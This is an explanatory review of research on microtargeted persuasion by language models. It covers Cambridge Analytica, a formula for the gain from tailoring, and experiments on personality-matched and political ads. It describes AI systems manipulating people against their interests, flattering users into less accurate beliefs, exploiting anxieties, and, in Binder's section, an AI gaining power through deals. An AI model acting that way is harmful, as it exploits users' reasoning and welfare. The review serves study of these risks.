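# Microtargeted persuasion with language models, and the risk of persuading people against their own interests

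## What microtargeting is, and what it means to persuade someone against their interests

Microtargeting is the use of data about an individual or a small group to choose or write a message meant to persuade them. Political campaigns use it to win votes, and companies use it to sell things. The data can be as plain as an age and a postcode or as intimate as a guess at someone's personality. Personalisation is the part of microtargeting that fits the content of a message to one recipient's known or inferred traits. Until recently a person had to write every version, so advertisers made a few versions for a few large groups. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a different version for every recipient at almost no cost.

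How much microtargeting matters depends on whether a tailored message persuades better than a good generic one, and whether such persuasion can move people towards votes, purchases and beliefs that leave them worse off. A chatbot might be very persuasive for reasons other than personalisation, and a personalised message might benefit its reader.

### Who gets the message and what it says

Targeting means choosing who receives a message, and tailoring means adapting its content to the recipient. A campaign that posts the same leaflet only to undecided voters is targeting without tailoring. Most microtargeting combines the two, so it is hard to tell which one caused any effect.

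*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) separated the choice of audience from the content of the ad in a Facebook campaign for a British beauty retailer. The researchers wrote some ads to appeal to extraverted women and others to appeal to introverted women. They identified the two audiences by the pages people had "liked" on Facebook, since a large database of personality tests showed that liking "Making People Laugh" correlated with extraversion and liking "Stargate" with introversion. They showed both kinds of ad to both audiences, and women bought more often when the ad matched the audience. In another campaign, for a puzzle game, they kept the audience fixed and changed only the text. The players the company already targeted leaned introverted, so the researchers replaced a line about intense action with "Phew!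 Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tailored real political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. They asked ChatGPT to rephrase each ad twice, once for people high in openness to experience (a personality trait that covers curiosity and a taste for novelty) and once for people low in it. A campaign would still need targeting to get each version to the people it was written for.

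The beauty campaign compared matched ads with mismatched ones, which can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation because an ad written for extraverts may put introverts off. A fairer comparison is with a generic message, meaning the best message anyone could write without information about the recipient. The puzzle-game campaign came closer to this, since it used the company's standard ad as its baseline. The new ad might still have done better simply because it was better written, though Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

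### Microtargeting before language models

Political microtargeting in the United States starts with the voter file, a list of registered voters that campaigns supplement with data from commercial brokers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, began investigating political uses of personal data in 2017. Its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) listed some of the data that one consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, held in September 2015. The company had about 50 data points on each of 160 million people from voter files, about 500 on each of 160 million from consumer-data companies, and 3,000 on each of 100 million from another consumer file.

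Campaigns also use platforms to find people to target. A campaign uploads a list of people, and the platform builds a "lookalike audience" of other users who resemble them. Before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Vote Leave campaign gave personal data to a Canadian firm, AggregateIQ, which built lookalike audiences with Facebook's standard tool.

Personality became part of microtargeting through Facebook likes. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013) used data from more than 58,000 volunteers who had shared their likes and taken psychological tests. From the likes alone, a statistical model correctly distinguished Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases. It predicted the personality trait of openness almost as accurately as a person's score on a standard personality test predicts their score on a retake.

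Cambridge Analytica, part of the British SCL group, set out to apply this to the American electorate. The steps appear in the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission:

1. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, ran an app that asked Americans survey questions and requested access to their Facebook profiles, for a fee of a few dollars. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people agreed.
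2. The app collected their likes, and also the likes of 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had never dealt with the app.
3. Kogan trained an algorithm to predict the survey-takers' personality traits from their likes, then used it to score the friends, for whom there were no survey answers.
4. The partners matched the scores to voter records, so that a predicted personality sat beside a name and an address.

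The app told users that it would not download their names or any other identifiable information, but it collected their Facebook IDs. The FTC later found in an opinion that Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data deceptively. The company, by then bankrupt, did not respond to the complaint.

Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, claimed that it had swayed voters through their individual psychological vulnerabilities, and the company advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The UK Information Commissioner's Office thought the 5,000 figure might be exaggerated. It found that the company used mostly standard methods and free, widely used software, and judged that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had been used to train the models. Some of the company's staff also doubted its public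 claims.

The belief that Cambridge Analytica worked on the Brexit vote has persisted despite the ICO's investigation. Simchon and colleagues place the company in the Vote Leave campaign, and Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, repeat reports that it used Facebook data to target referendum voters. The ICO had the company's servers, so its account deserves more weight. It found no involvement in the referendum campaign beyond early enquiries about data from UKIP, an anti-EU party, and noted that the Facebook data Kogan supplied covered American voters.

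Less is known about what happened in the United States. The ICO suspected that some of the data was used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not determine whether any of it was used in a specific part of a campaign. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's internal communications because British authorities had seized them. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told a UK Parliament committee that the senators had never asked her office for them. Neither regulator measured whether an ad changed anyone's vote. The affair is therefore very poor evidence that personality-based ads work, though it is good evidence of how a company can gather intimate data by deceit.

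### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" broadly, to mean any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, and divides it into two kinds. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Coercion is not a form of persuasion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes it as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer wants. A robbery victim who hands over a wallet, for example, is still reasoning well.

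Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family misses clear cases. For example, trickery accounts miss nagging and emotional blackmail, and pressure accounts miss lies told without pressure. A broad definition works best for reading experiments: manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, for instance through deception or pressure.

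Susser and colleagues hold a narrower view that is especially relevant to microtargeting. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering another person's decision by exploiting that person's vulnerabilities. Noggle objects that people usually notice peer pressure and guilt trips, which most of us would still call manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually failed attempts at covert influence, and that a person who notices an influence can take it into account when deciding.

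The disagreement affects how to judge a message whose recipient does not know it is personalised. On the hidden-influence view, such a message is suspect if the hidden tailoring exploits a weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues see little harm in personalisation itself. Giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work is ordinary good advice, and they regard tailoring a rational argument to its audience as part of the persuader's job. They worry that personalisation makes manipulation more effective, for example when a persuader sends frightening messages to someone they know is prone to anxiety. Those messages are wrong on both views, but the views differ on whether a stranger may secretly tailor a sound argument to a private fact about the recipient.

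### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm, which occurs when persuasion subverts a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs when the person ends up worse off as a result. Either can occur alone. There is outcome harm without process harm when excellent arguments persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal to a child who, unknown to anyone, is allergic to an ingredient. Noggle imagines the reverse, a man who manipulates a woman into keeping to her own decision to leave an abusive partner. She is better off, but many people would still say it would have been preferable to help her some other way.

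Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm of manipulation is the loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own decisions for one's own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that online manipulation deprives people of autonomy needs to show it by experiment. This objection does not apply to outcome harm, and outcomes are easier to measure. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind's Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define outcome harm by whether the change goes against the person's self-interest. The EU's AI Act sets a higher threshold of "significant harm".

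### Three tests of a person's interests

Anyone who says that a person acted against their own interests is claiming to know what those interests are. Three tests make this claim easier to check. Suppose a chatbot has talked a shopper into buying an expensive kettle.

By the test of **informed rejection**, persuasion goes against a person's interests if she would have refused had she known all the relevant facts. A shopper might not have bought a kettle, for instance, if she had known that the shop next door sold the same one for £20 less. The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed a similar test in 1980. In the version Noggle quotes, Goodin asks whether an influence is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the person's "putative will", roughly what they would presumably want. Nobody can observe a fully informed shopper, but an experimenter can give her the missing facts and ask whether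 she would still buy the kettle.

To test for **regret on disclosure**, a researcher could tell the shopper that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation and ask whether she wants her money back. Susser and colleagues observe that people who discover they have been manipulated "feel played". That feeling is evidence about how they were persuaded. A shopper can resent the trick and still like the kettle, so the researcher has to ask separately whether she would now choose differently.

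Under the **measured loss** test, persuasion goes against a person's interests if it leaves her worse off by a standard she herself cares about, such as money, health or the accuracy of her beliefs. This test is the easiest to run and the easiest to misuse, since the researcher usually picks the standard. Averages can also mislead. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that advice to track calories can help one person reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight.

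The calorie example also shows that a counter-attitudinal message, one that argues against a view the recipient already holds, is not necessarily harmful, and that a message the recipient agrees with can be. If an underweight man believes he should eat less, a chatbot that praises his plan and offers to count his calories damages his health, while one that argues him out of the plan does him good. Agreement can also make people's beliefs less accurate. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an assistant that learns that its user does not think humans cause climate change, and so shows the user less that would challenge the idea. The user has a pleasant time but ends up further from the truth. An experiment that finds people moving away from their starting opinions therefore measures persuasive power. Whether the change harmed them has to be measured separately, and many experiments do not measure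 it.

All three tests are hardest to apply to votes. Fully informed people still vote differently because they want different things, and many consider other people's welfare as much as their own. Regret is a poor guide because a voter may turn against a party for reasons unrelated to the ad. Loss is even harder to measure because one vote almost never decides an election, and nobody can observe how the losing side would have governed.

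Carrella and colleagues repeat an allegation that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign showed African-American voters ads about Hillary Clinton's past remarks to discourage them from voting. Matz and colleagues called a similar report of voter suppression uncertain. If the campaign did this and the remarks were genuine, some of those voters may have learned something they wanted to know, but others may have decided not to vote when they would have voted had they known who was paying for the ad and why.

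The process of persuasion is easier to judge than its outcome. Carrella and colleagues note that private messages let a party promise different things to different voters without opponents being able to object. Voters who could compare all the promises would have good reason to distrust them, whichever party they prefer. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly focus on process harm in general because people agree about it more readily than about outcomes.

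### How studies express the size of an effect

Experiments on persuasion report their results in three main units, and the same finding can look large in one and small in another.

**Percentage points.** Researchers often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If a control group averages 50 and a group that talked to a chatbot averages 58, the effect is 8 percentage points. This is an average, so everyone may have moved by 8 points, or one person in ten may have moved by 80 and the rest not at all. It does not mean that 8% of people changed their minds.

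The **standard deviation** measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing an effect by it lets readers compare studies that used different scales. For example, a shift of 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 is 0.2 standard deviations, and so is a shift of 0.2 points on a 1 to 5 scale with a standard deviation of 1.

**Odds ratios.** For yes-or-no outcomes such as a purchase, the odds are the number of people who did the thing divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. In the beauty campaign, 238 of the 1,576,505 women who saw a matched ad bought something, compared with 152 of the 1,553,488 who saw a mismatched one. The odds ratio is 1.54, but because purchases were rare, the difference is only about 15 buyers per 100,000 women instead of 10. A similar ratio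 means far more people when the outcome is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 60% has an odds ratio of 1.5 and adds 10,000 people per 100,000.

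## Theory: how a language model tailors a message and when tailoring should pay

Tailoring a message to a person takes five steps: collect data about the person, infer a profile, write a message that fits the profile, measure the response, and adjust. Campaigns followed similar steps before language models, but the models have changed each of them.

### From data to message

To get personal data, Cambridge Analytica's partners had to pay people to use an app, whereas a chatbot company gets it from what users type while asking for something else. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a chatbot's memory from its inferences. Memory holds facts from earlier conversations, which the system stores and later gives the model as background. An inference is a conclusion about something the user never said. For example, if a woman asks for help with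 an email requesting sick leave, a model can make a plausible guess about her job, her health and how she gets on with her manager, though she has described none of them.

Monteiro and colleagues generated inferences like these from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and asked the users to evaluate 215 of the inferences. The users were more curious than distressed. They were much less comfortable with advertisers using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider using them. OpenAI has already introduced advertisements personalised to the conversation.

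Language models often misjudge people's personalities from conversation. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Coifman (2025) had language models rate speakers' personalities from 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The ratings were then compared with the speakers' own answers to a standard questionnaire. The correlation never rose above 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

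In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked people to check the traits that a model had extracted from real chatbot conversations. The participants judged an additional 22% of these traits problematic, compared with traits from artificial conversations. Many of the problematic traits were overgeneralisations, such as inferring from one translation request that a user was learning French. The model also sometimes treated details of a task as facts about the user. When a user asked for a fictional cover letter, for example, it recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. The researchers then trained a small model to flag unsupported traits and sent those traits back for revision, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to above 90% in a small trial.

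A profile also has to contain the right facts. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The system it describes searches a person's old posts for information relevant to the current topic. For a post about healthcare, it might look for signs that the author values individual autonomy above collective benefit. With these profiles, one model's score at predicting which replies would succeed rose from 33% to 47%, on a measure that penalises both missed successes and false alarms, while another model's rose only from 25% to 28%. Predictions were often worse with a general summary of the person's history than with no profile.

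A campaign with six ads can show each one to thousands of people and measure which works. When a model writes a new message for every recipient, nobody has tested that message before it goes out, so the sender relies on the model's prediction of what will persuade that person.

People are poor at guessing which messages will persuade others. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that Hillary Clinton's young, highly political campaign staff wrongly assumed that what worked on them would also work on swing voters. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, tested many theories about what makes a message persuasive and found that none reliably predicted which messages were strong and which were weak.

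Campaigns run experiments to learn which messages persuade voters. In *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 such experiments from the American elections of 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. A chatbot can also adjust its message within a single conversation, based on the other person's replies. If an argument about cost doesn't persuade someone, the model can try one about fairness. Replies are an imperfect measure of persuasion, since people may agree politely without changing what they do.

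### When a tailored message beats a generic one

Suppose that a sender knows exactly how far every available message would move every person. The gain from personalisation is then:

gain = (the average, over people, of each person's best message effect) − (the average effect of the single best message)

If e(i, m) is the effect of message m on person i, the gain from tailoring is meanᵢ [maxₘ e(i, m)] − maxₘ [meanᵢ e(i, m)]. The gain cannot be negative if the sender knows every e(i, m), because the sender could always give everyone the message with the highest average effect. It is zero unless people differ in which message affects them most.

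Take two groups of equal size and two messages, with effects in percentage points:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Group 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Sending either message to everyone moves people 3 points on average. Perfect targeting moves them 4, a gain of 1 point. If the sender's profiles put people in the correct group 70% of the time, the average effect is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4 points. At 50% accuracy it is 3, the same as sending everyone one message. Below 50%, the sender would do better to ignore the profiles. At 40%, for example, targeting moves people only 2.8 points.

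The profile has to be even more accurate when one group is larger than the other. If group 1 contains 80% of people, sending message A to everyone averages 3.6 points, and a profile that is equally accurate for both groups must be right more than 80% of the time to beat that.

Coifman's result suggests how accurate guesses from conversation might be. If real and guessed personality scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.27 means the guesses place about 59% of people on the correct side of the average. For two equal groups divided by such a trait, tailoring would move people about 3.2 points, roughly a sixth of the gain available from perfect knowledge.

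Tailoring can also be useless when people differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded. Suppose message A moves group 1 by 6 points and group 2 by 2, while message B moves them by 5 and 1. Group 1 is much easier to persuade, but A is the better message for both groups. If the groups are the same size, perfect targeting and sending everyone A both average 4 points. The campaign should therefore spend its money on finding message A. Hewitt's experiments suggest that this is often the case in politics. One message could be many times as effective as another for the same goal, but the subgroup differences that tailoring relies on were unreliable and varied from issue to issue.

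Language models can raise both terms of the subtraction. If a model wrote a message C that moved both groups 4 points, personalisation would add nothing in the first example, however accurate the profiles. This makes a null result hard to interpret. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were, on average, no more persuasive than its generic ones. Hackenburg gave the Oxford Internet Institute two plausible explanations: tailoring text may be a weak technique in itself, or the model may be bad at it. Better models would help only if the second explanation is correct.

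### An estimate from political ads

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues estimated the gain from targeting political video ads in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). According to MIT News, their study began in 2022 with more than 23,000 people. Some saw one of many ads about either universal basic income or an immigration bill called the US Citizenship Act of 2021, while a control group read only basic information about the policy. The researchers then trained a statistical model on the results to predict which ad would work best on which kind of person.

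They then recruited more than 5,000 new participants to compare campaign strategies. Apart from a control group, each person saw the ad with the best average result, an ad picked at random, or the ad that the model chose for them. The gain in the formula is the difference in results between the model's choices and the best single ad, which already reflects the model's mistakes.

Choosing the ad by one trait, such as party affiliation, was 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single ad. If the best single ad moved opinion by 2 points, for example, the targeted ads would move it by 3.4. The advantage varied a good deal between the two policies. On immigration, the targeted ads were more than twice as persuasive, according to *Political micro targeting*, an overview of the evidence by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

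Adding more traits, up to four, brought no further benefit. One likely reason is that four yes-or-no traits divide people into 16 types instead of two. The estimate of how an ad works on each type then rests on an eighth as many people, so an ad is more likely to look best by chance. Party affiliation may also already capture most of what matters for choosing an ad.

In a second experiment, the campaign could talk to different people about different issues. This targeting did no better than showing everyone the same well-tested ad, although it clearly beat sending out untested ads.

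The study is good evidence that people sometimes differ enough for tailoring to make ads more persuasive. It does not show that a language model can achieve the same gain, because the software only chose among finished ads that thousands of people had already watched. David Rand, a co-author, expects political targeting to be harder than commercial targeting. Facebook can see whether someone bought a product and use that to improve the next ad, but a campaign has much less reliable information about how people voted.

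### Persuading simulated people

Researchers can give a language model a complete profile of a simulated person, which nobody has for a real one. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten language models could persuade simulated "clients" in debates based on ChangeMyView, in counselling sessions, and in everyday requests such as asking for a lift to the airport. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 played each client from a written profile of traits such as personality and speaking style, then scored how far the client had moved, on a 9-point scale. Giving the persuaders the full profile and telling them to plan around it raised the score by 18.24% on average.

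The profile's accuracy mattered, though less than the formula would suggest. Qwen3-8B, a small persuader, averaged 4.05 without a profile, 3.74 with a profile chosen to be as unlike the client as possible, and 4.80 with the right one. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.81 in debates without a profile, 5.17 with the wrong one, and 5.87 with the right one. The wrong profile still improved DeepSeek's score by about a third as much as the right one did, perhaps because the instruction to plan around a listener helps even when the description is mistaken.

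Han and colleagues also trained a small model to guess the client's profile during the conversation. Its guesses raised DeepSeek's average across all three settings from 4.47 to 5.05, compared with 5.30 when DeepSeek had the true profile.

The simulation probably exaggerates how much a profile helps a persuader. A simulated client bases its reactions on its profile, so a persuader who has the profile knows much of what determines them. A real voter's reactions depend mostly on things that her age, job and manner of speaking don't reveal. The simulated client also doesn't spend money or vote, and it has no time after the conversation to change its mind back. The researchers compared simulated clients with people, but only five people took part, in 50 conversations, and the scores for people and for their simulated versions correlated at between 0.45 and 0.50.

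Using a language model as the judge could also inflate the measured benefit of a profile. Zhang and colleagues found that language models widely rated personalised replies as better than generic ones, while people judged them no better in 54.6% of cases. The study tested ordinary helpful answers, not attempts at persuasion, so the same bias may not appear when models judge persuasive messages.

### Small effects and large audiences

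Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that their personality-tailored ads had rather small effects, and argue that small effects become substantial at scale. The calculation behind this claim is:

people persuaded = people reached × share who attend × effect on those who attend

Simchon and colleagues estimated from a simulation that matching an ad's style to the reader's personality would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 exposed. This assumes that all 100,000 pay attention, as people do in a survey. If one in ten did, the number would be 249. The estimate also relies on people's ratings of how persuasive an ad was, which are a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. Its baseline is a partly mismatched ad instead of a generic one.

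In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured attention directly by placing ads on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, reaching 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. In the researchers' survey experiment, a conversation about tuition fees for undocumented immigrants raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points some weeks later. Applying the 5-point effect to the 1.1 million conversations gives about 57,000 votes.

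Those votes come from the whole conversation, including persuasive elements that aren't tailored to the recipient. If tailoring added 0.4 points, as the 70% profile does in the two-group example, it would account for roughly 4,500 of them.

Chen and colleagues estimate that winning a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. The comparison depends heavily on how much they discounted the effect of video. Because people pay less attention to ads in real life than in a survey, the researchers kept only 1% of the effect they had measured for video, the lowest estimate from any of the 12 experts they consulted. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, a vote won by video would cost about $7, much less than one won by the chatbot.

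A further reply to the argument from scale is that rival campaigns may cancel each other out. If two sides reach the same number of people and move them equally far in opposite directions, the result of the election does not change. Tailoring then gives one side an advantage only if the other cannot tailor, and in the example that advantage is 0.4 points per person.

But rivals are seldom equal. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments give an advantage to campaigns that can afford to run them and then show the winning ads widely, so testing can increase the influence of money. Even when opposing campaigns cancel out, each may have misled different people, so the election result is better protected than individual voters are. Shoppers have even less protection, because competing shops all want to sell kettles and hardly anyone pays for ads advising people to keep the one they have.

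### Persuasion that serves the person persuaded

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that most persuasion works by honestly telling people what would benefit them, because the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is. If so, better tailoring would mean better advice. A very capable AI could learn what many people want, find deals that benefit both them and itself, and explain to each person what they would gain.

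Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate in the 1950s, when the position carried little formal power. Johnson found out which committees senators wanted and treated all 203 committee seats as tradable. Senators who exchanged seats got ones they valued more, and Johnson gained influence over them, although many disliked and distrusted him. Binder compares him to a market maker, a trader who stands between buyers and sellers and keeps a small share of each deal.

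Binder does not think such persuasion is safe. Each person might gain from their own deal with an AI and still wish the AI had not become so powerful, but one person's refusal would do almost nothing to stop it from gaining that power. Competing AIs might have to offer people better terms, but Binder doubts the competition would stay even, since an AI that finds slightly better deals can use the proceeds to extend its lead.

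The argument is strongest for a persuader who can choose what to propose. Johnson had seats to exchange and could look for a trade that suited each senator. A company with one model of kettle to sell, or a campaign with one candidate, has a fixed goal, and some of the people it reaches would be better off refusing. True and complete evidence would put those people off, so the persuader gains by hiding or distorting it. Johnson also used pressure. Binder mentions that he cajoled and harassed senators, who also knew they might lose future favours if they displeased him.

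*Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh, 2024) models mathematically how a seller can profit in this way. A single seller can use advertising to raise each customer's willingness to pay, and larger increases cost more. Suppose customers value the product at amounts spread evenly between £0 and £1. Without advertising, the seller makes the most money at a price of 50p. If ads have to raise everyone's willingness to pay by the same amount, the best price is 57p.

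With individual targeting, the price is about 82p, because the seller can find people who value the product at less than that and persuade each of them just enough to buy. A customer who thought it worth 70p and pays 82p has lost 12p by her original valuation. She may have lost nothing if the ad made her enjoy the product more, a case Dai and Koh analyse separately. Customers who would have bought it anyway pay a higher price.

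The same precision could help customers overall. Someone who controlled the advertising and wanted to benefit customers could use it to create enough extra demand at a low price that the seller would cut the price to about 27p. Some people would still pay more than the product was originally worth to them.

A seller who overdoes this may lose customers once they notice, so it matters how long they take to notice. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that recommends products to a user who learns their quality slowly. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and the platform can use data about similar users to identify them. In Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, Makhdoumi gives the example of predicting what triggers impulse buying.

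In this model, better data make users better off if the gloss wears off quickly, because the platform then does best by recommending good products. If the gloss lasts, the same data make users worse off, and a larger range of products gives the platform more low-quality but glossy ones to recommend. Buyers therefore have some protection with a kettle, whose faults usually show within weeks, but less with a pension, whose faults may not show for thirty years.

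## Experiments with single tailored messages

The simplest way to test personalisation is to show a person one message and ask what she thinks afterwards. Researchers have published several such experiments since 2024, and their results conflict. Most tested GPT-3, ChatGPT or GPT-4, so the results apply to the models of 2023 and 2024. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most studies of persuasion by language models use generic messages rather than tailored ones.

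### Ads matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for "someone who is reserved and quiet". Then 120 people rated on a scale which ad they found more effective. Ratings shifted 0.40 standard deviations towards the extravert's ad for each additional standard deviation of extraversion. Openness and conscientiousness (being organised and careful) had similar effects, but agreeableness did not.

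Across the seven experiments, the researchers tested 33 effects of matching a message to a trait. The matched message did better in 30 of them, and in 20 the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large.

Most of these tests compared a matched message with one written for a different kind of person, and only the last experiment used generic ads. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured months earlier, and ChatGPT 3.5 wrote each of them an ad for a weekend in Rome based on their most unusual trait. People low in conscientiousness, for example, read an ad with the line "who cares about schedules and plans?" The generic ads came from the prompt "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome".

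People who saw the personalised ad first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a generic ad first, and said they would pay $117 more for the trip. Everyone then saw the other kind of ad, and when each person's two answers were compared, people said they would pay $58 more after the personalised one. The experiment also included ads for Nike sneakers. The personalised sneaker ad was rated 0.17 points higher and people said they would pay $5 more, but both differences could be due to chance.

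*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the British study of rephrased Facebook ads, found smaller effects. In each of its two tests of AI-written ads, about 800 people rated ten ads on a scale of 1 to 5, and Simchon and colleagues calculated the distance between each ad's style and the reader's level of openness. Each extra standard deviation of distance lowered the rating by 0.03 points for ads written by ChatGPT and by 0.01 points for ads written by GPT-3, though chance could explain the GPT-3 result. For the original ads, the drop was 0.07 to 0.08 points, a stronger matching effect than the tailored ads showed. The original ads may also have differed in subject, in which case open-minded readers could simply have preferred some of the causes.

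The personality experiment in Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), *LLM-Generated Ads*, used GPT-3.5 and first appeared in a short version in 2024. The researchers recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them a one-line ad for an invented phone. Readers high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 after seeing the ad GPT-3.5 wrote for open people, while other readers of the same ad rated it 3.71. An ad for people high in neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions) did no better with them than with other readers.

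These comparisons are between two kinds of people who read the same ad. Open-minded people might like new phones more whatever the ad says, and there is no way to check this without a generic ad for comparison.

### Tailoring political messages live

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* is the largest of these experiments, with 8,587 American participants. Participants gave ten facts about themselves, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. For some of them, GPT-4 used between one and nine of these facts to write an argument of about 200 words while they waited, in July 2023. Others read a generic argument from GPT-4, or one tailored to facts that were wrong for them. A control group read nothing.

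Compared with the control group, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83, and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The gap between the generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, because its reported P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3.6 points worse with tailoring to 0.8 points better.

The results varied between the four issues. On sanctions against China, tailored messages moved people 7.29 points and generic ones 11.94. On support for NATO, the figures were 5.62 and 8.37. Tailored messages looked slightly better on digital privacy, at 8.02 points against 6.37, but the difference could be due to chance. No message had a detectable effect on opinions about renewable energy, which most participants already supported.

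Giving GPT-4 one more fact about the reader added 0.13 points on average, too little to distinguish from zero, and no single trait worked better than the others.

Hackenburg and Margetts add a third possible explanation, besides tailoring being a weak technique or GPT-4 being bad at it. Training on human feedback can push a model towards the most common view within a group. A message for a Democrat then addresses a stereotype, which may put off the many Democrats who don't fit it.

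Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar result in two experiments from May 2024, one about immigration with 1,862 people and one about politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, if they had one. Some people read a generic message, and others read one based on their answers about themselves, including their religion, income, home town and politics. Two further groups had a short conversation with the model.

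The researchers measured people's opinions before and after the message. Opinions shifted by about 2.5 to 4 points in nearly every group, and the tailored message had no clear advantage over the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points.

Argyle and colleagues also checked what GPT-4 had changed when it tailored a message. They had a newer model, GPT-4o, summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence. The full texts of tailored and generic messages differed noticeably, but the summaries overlapped strongly. GPT-4 seems to have given different people much the same argument in different words. This suited the researchers, who wanted to isolate the effect of customisation, but it also limited what tailoring could achieve, because two versions of the same argument are likely to persuade the same people.

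### What the null result means

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality-matched ads, wrote to the journal to warn against treating the GPT-4 experiment as proof that AI cannot make personalised persuasion more effective. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, summarise their two arguments for expecting a null result. GPT-4 might not have personalised the messages enough, and the experiment used "simple sociodemographics", whereas Teeny and Matz's own research used "rich psychological characteristics".

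Hackenburg and Margetts accept the first argument. In their data, readers noticed the tailoring only slightly. People who read a tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. They call the second argument puzzling, because decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender strongly shape how people vote and respond to messages. Campaigns also have this information but rarely have personality scores.

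They also deny having concluded that personalisation doesn't work. They tested one model with one way of prompting it, and wrote that their findings might be "a lower bound for the microtargeting capacities of LLMs". They expected that stronger models or different experiments might find a benefit. They think the result shows that adding personal data to a prompt does not guarantee a more persuasive message, and that a benefit might require richer data and more elaborate methods.

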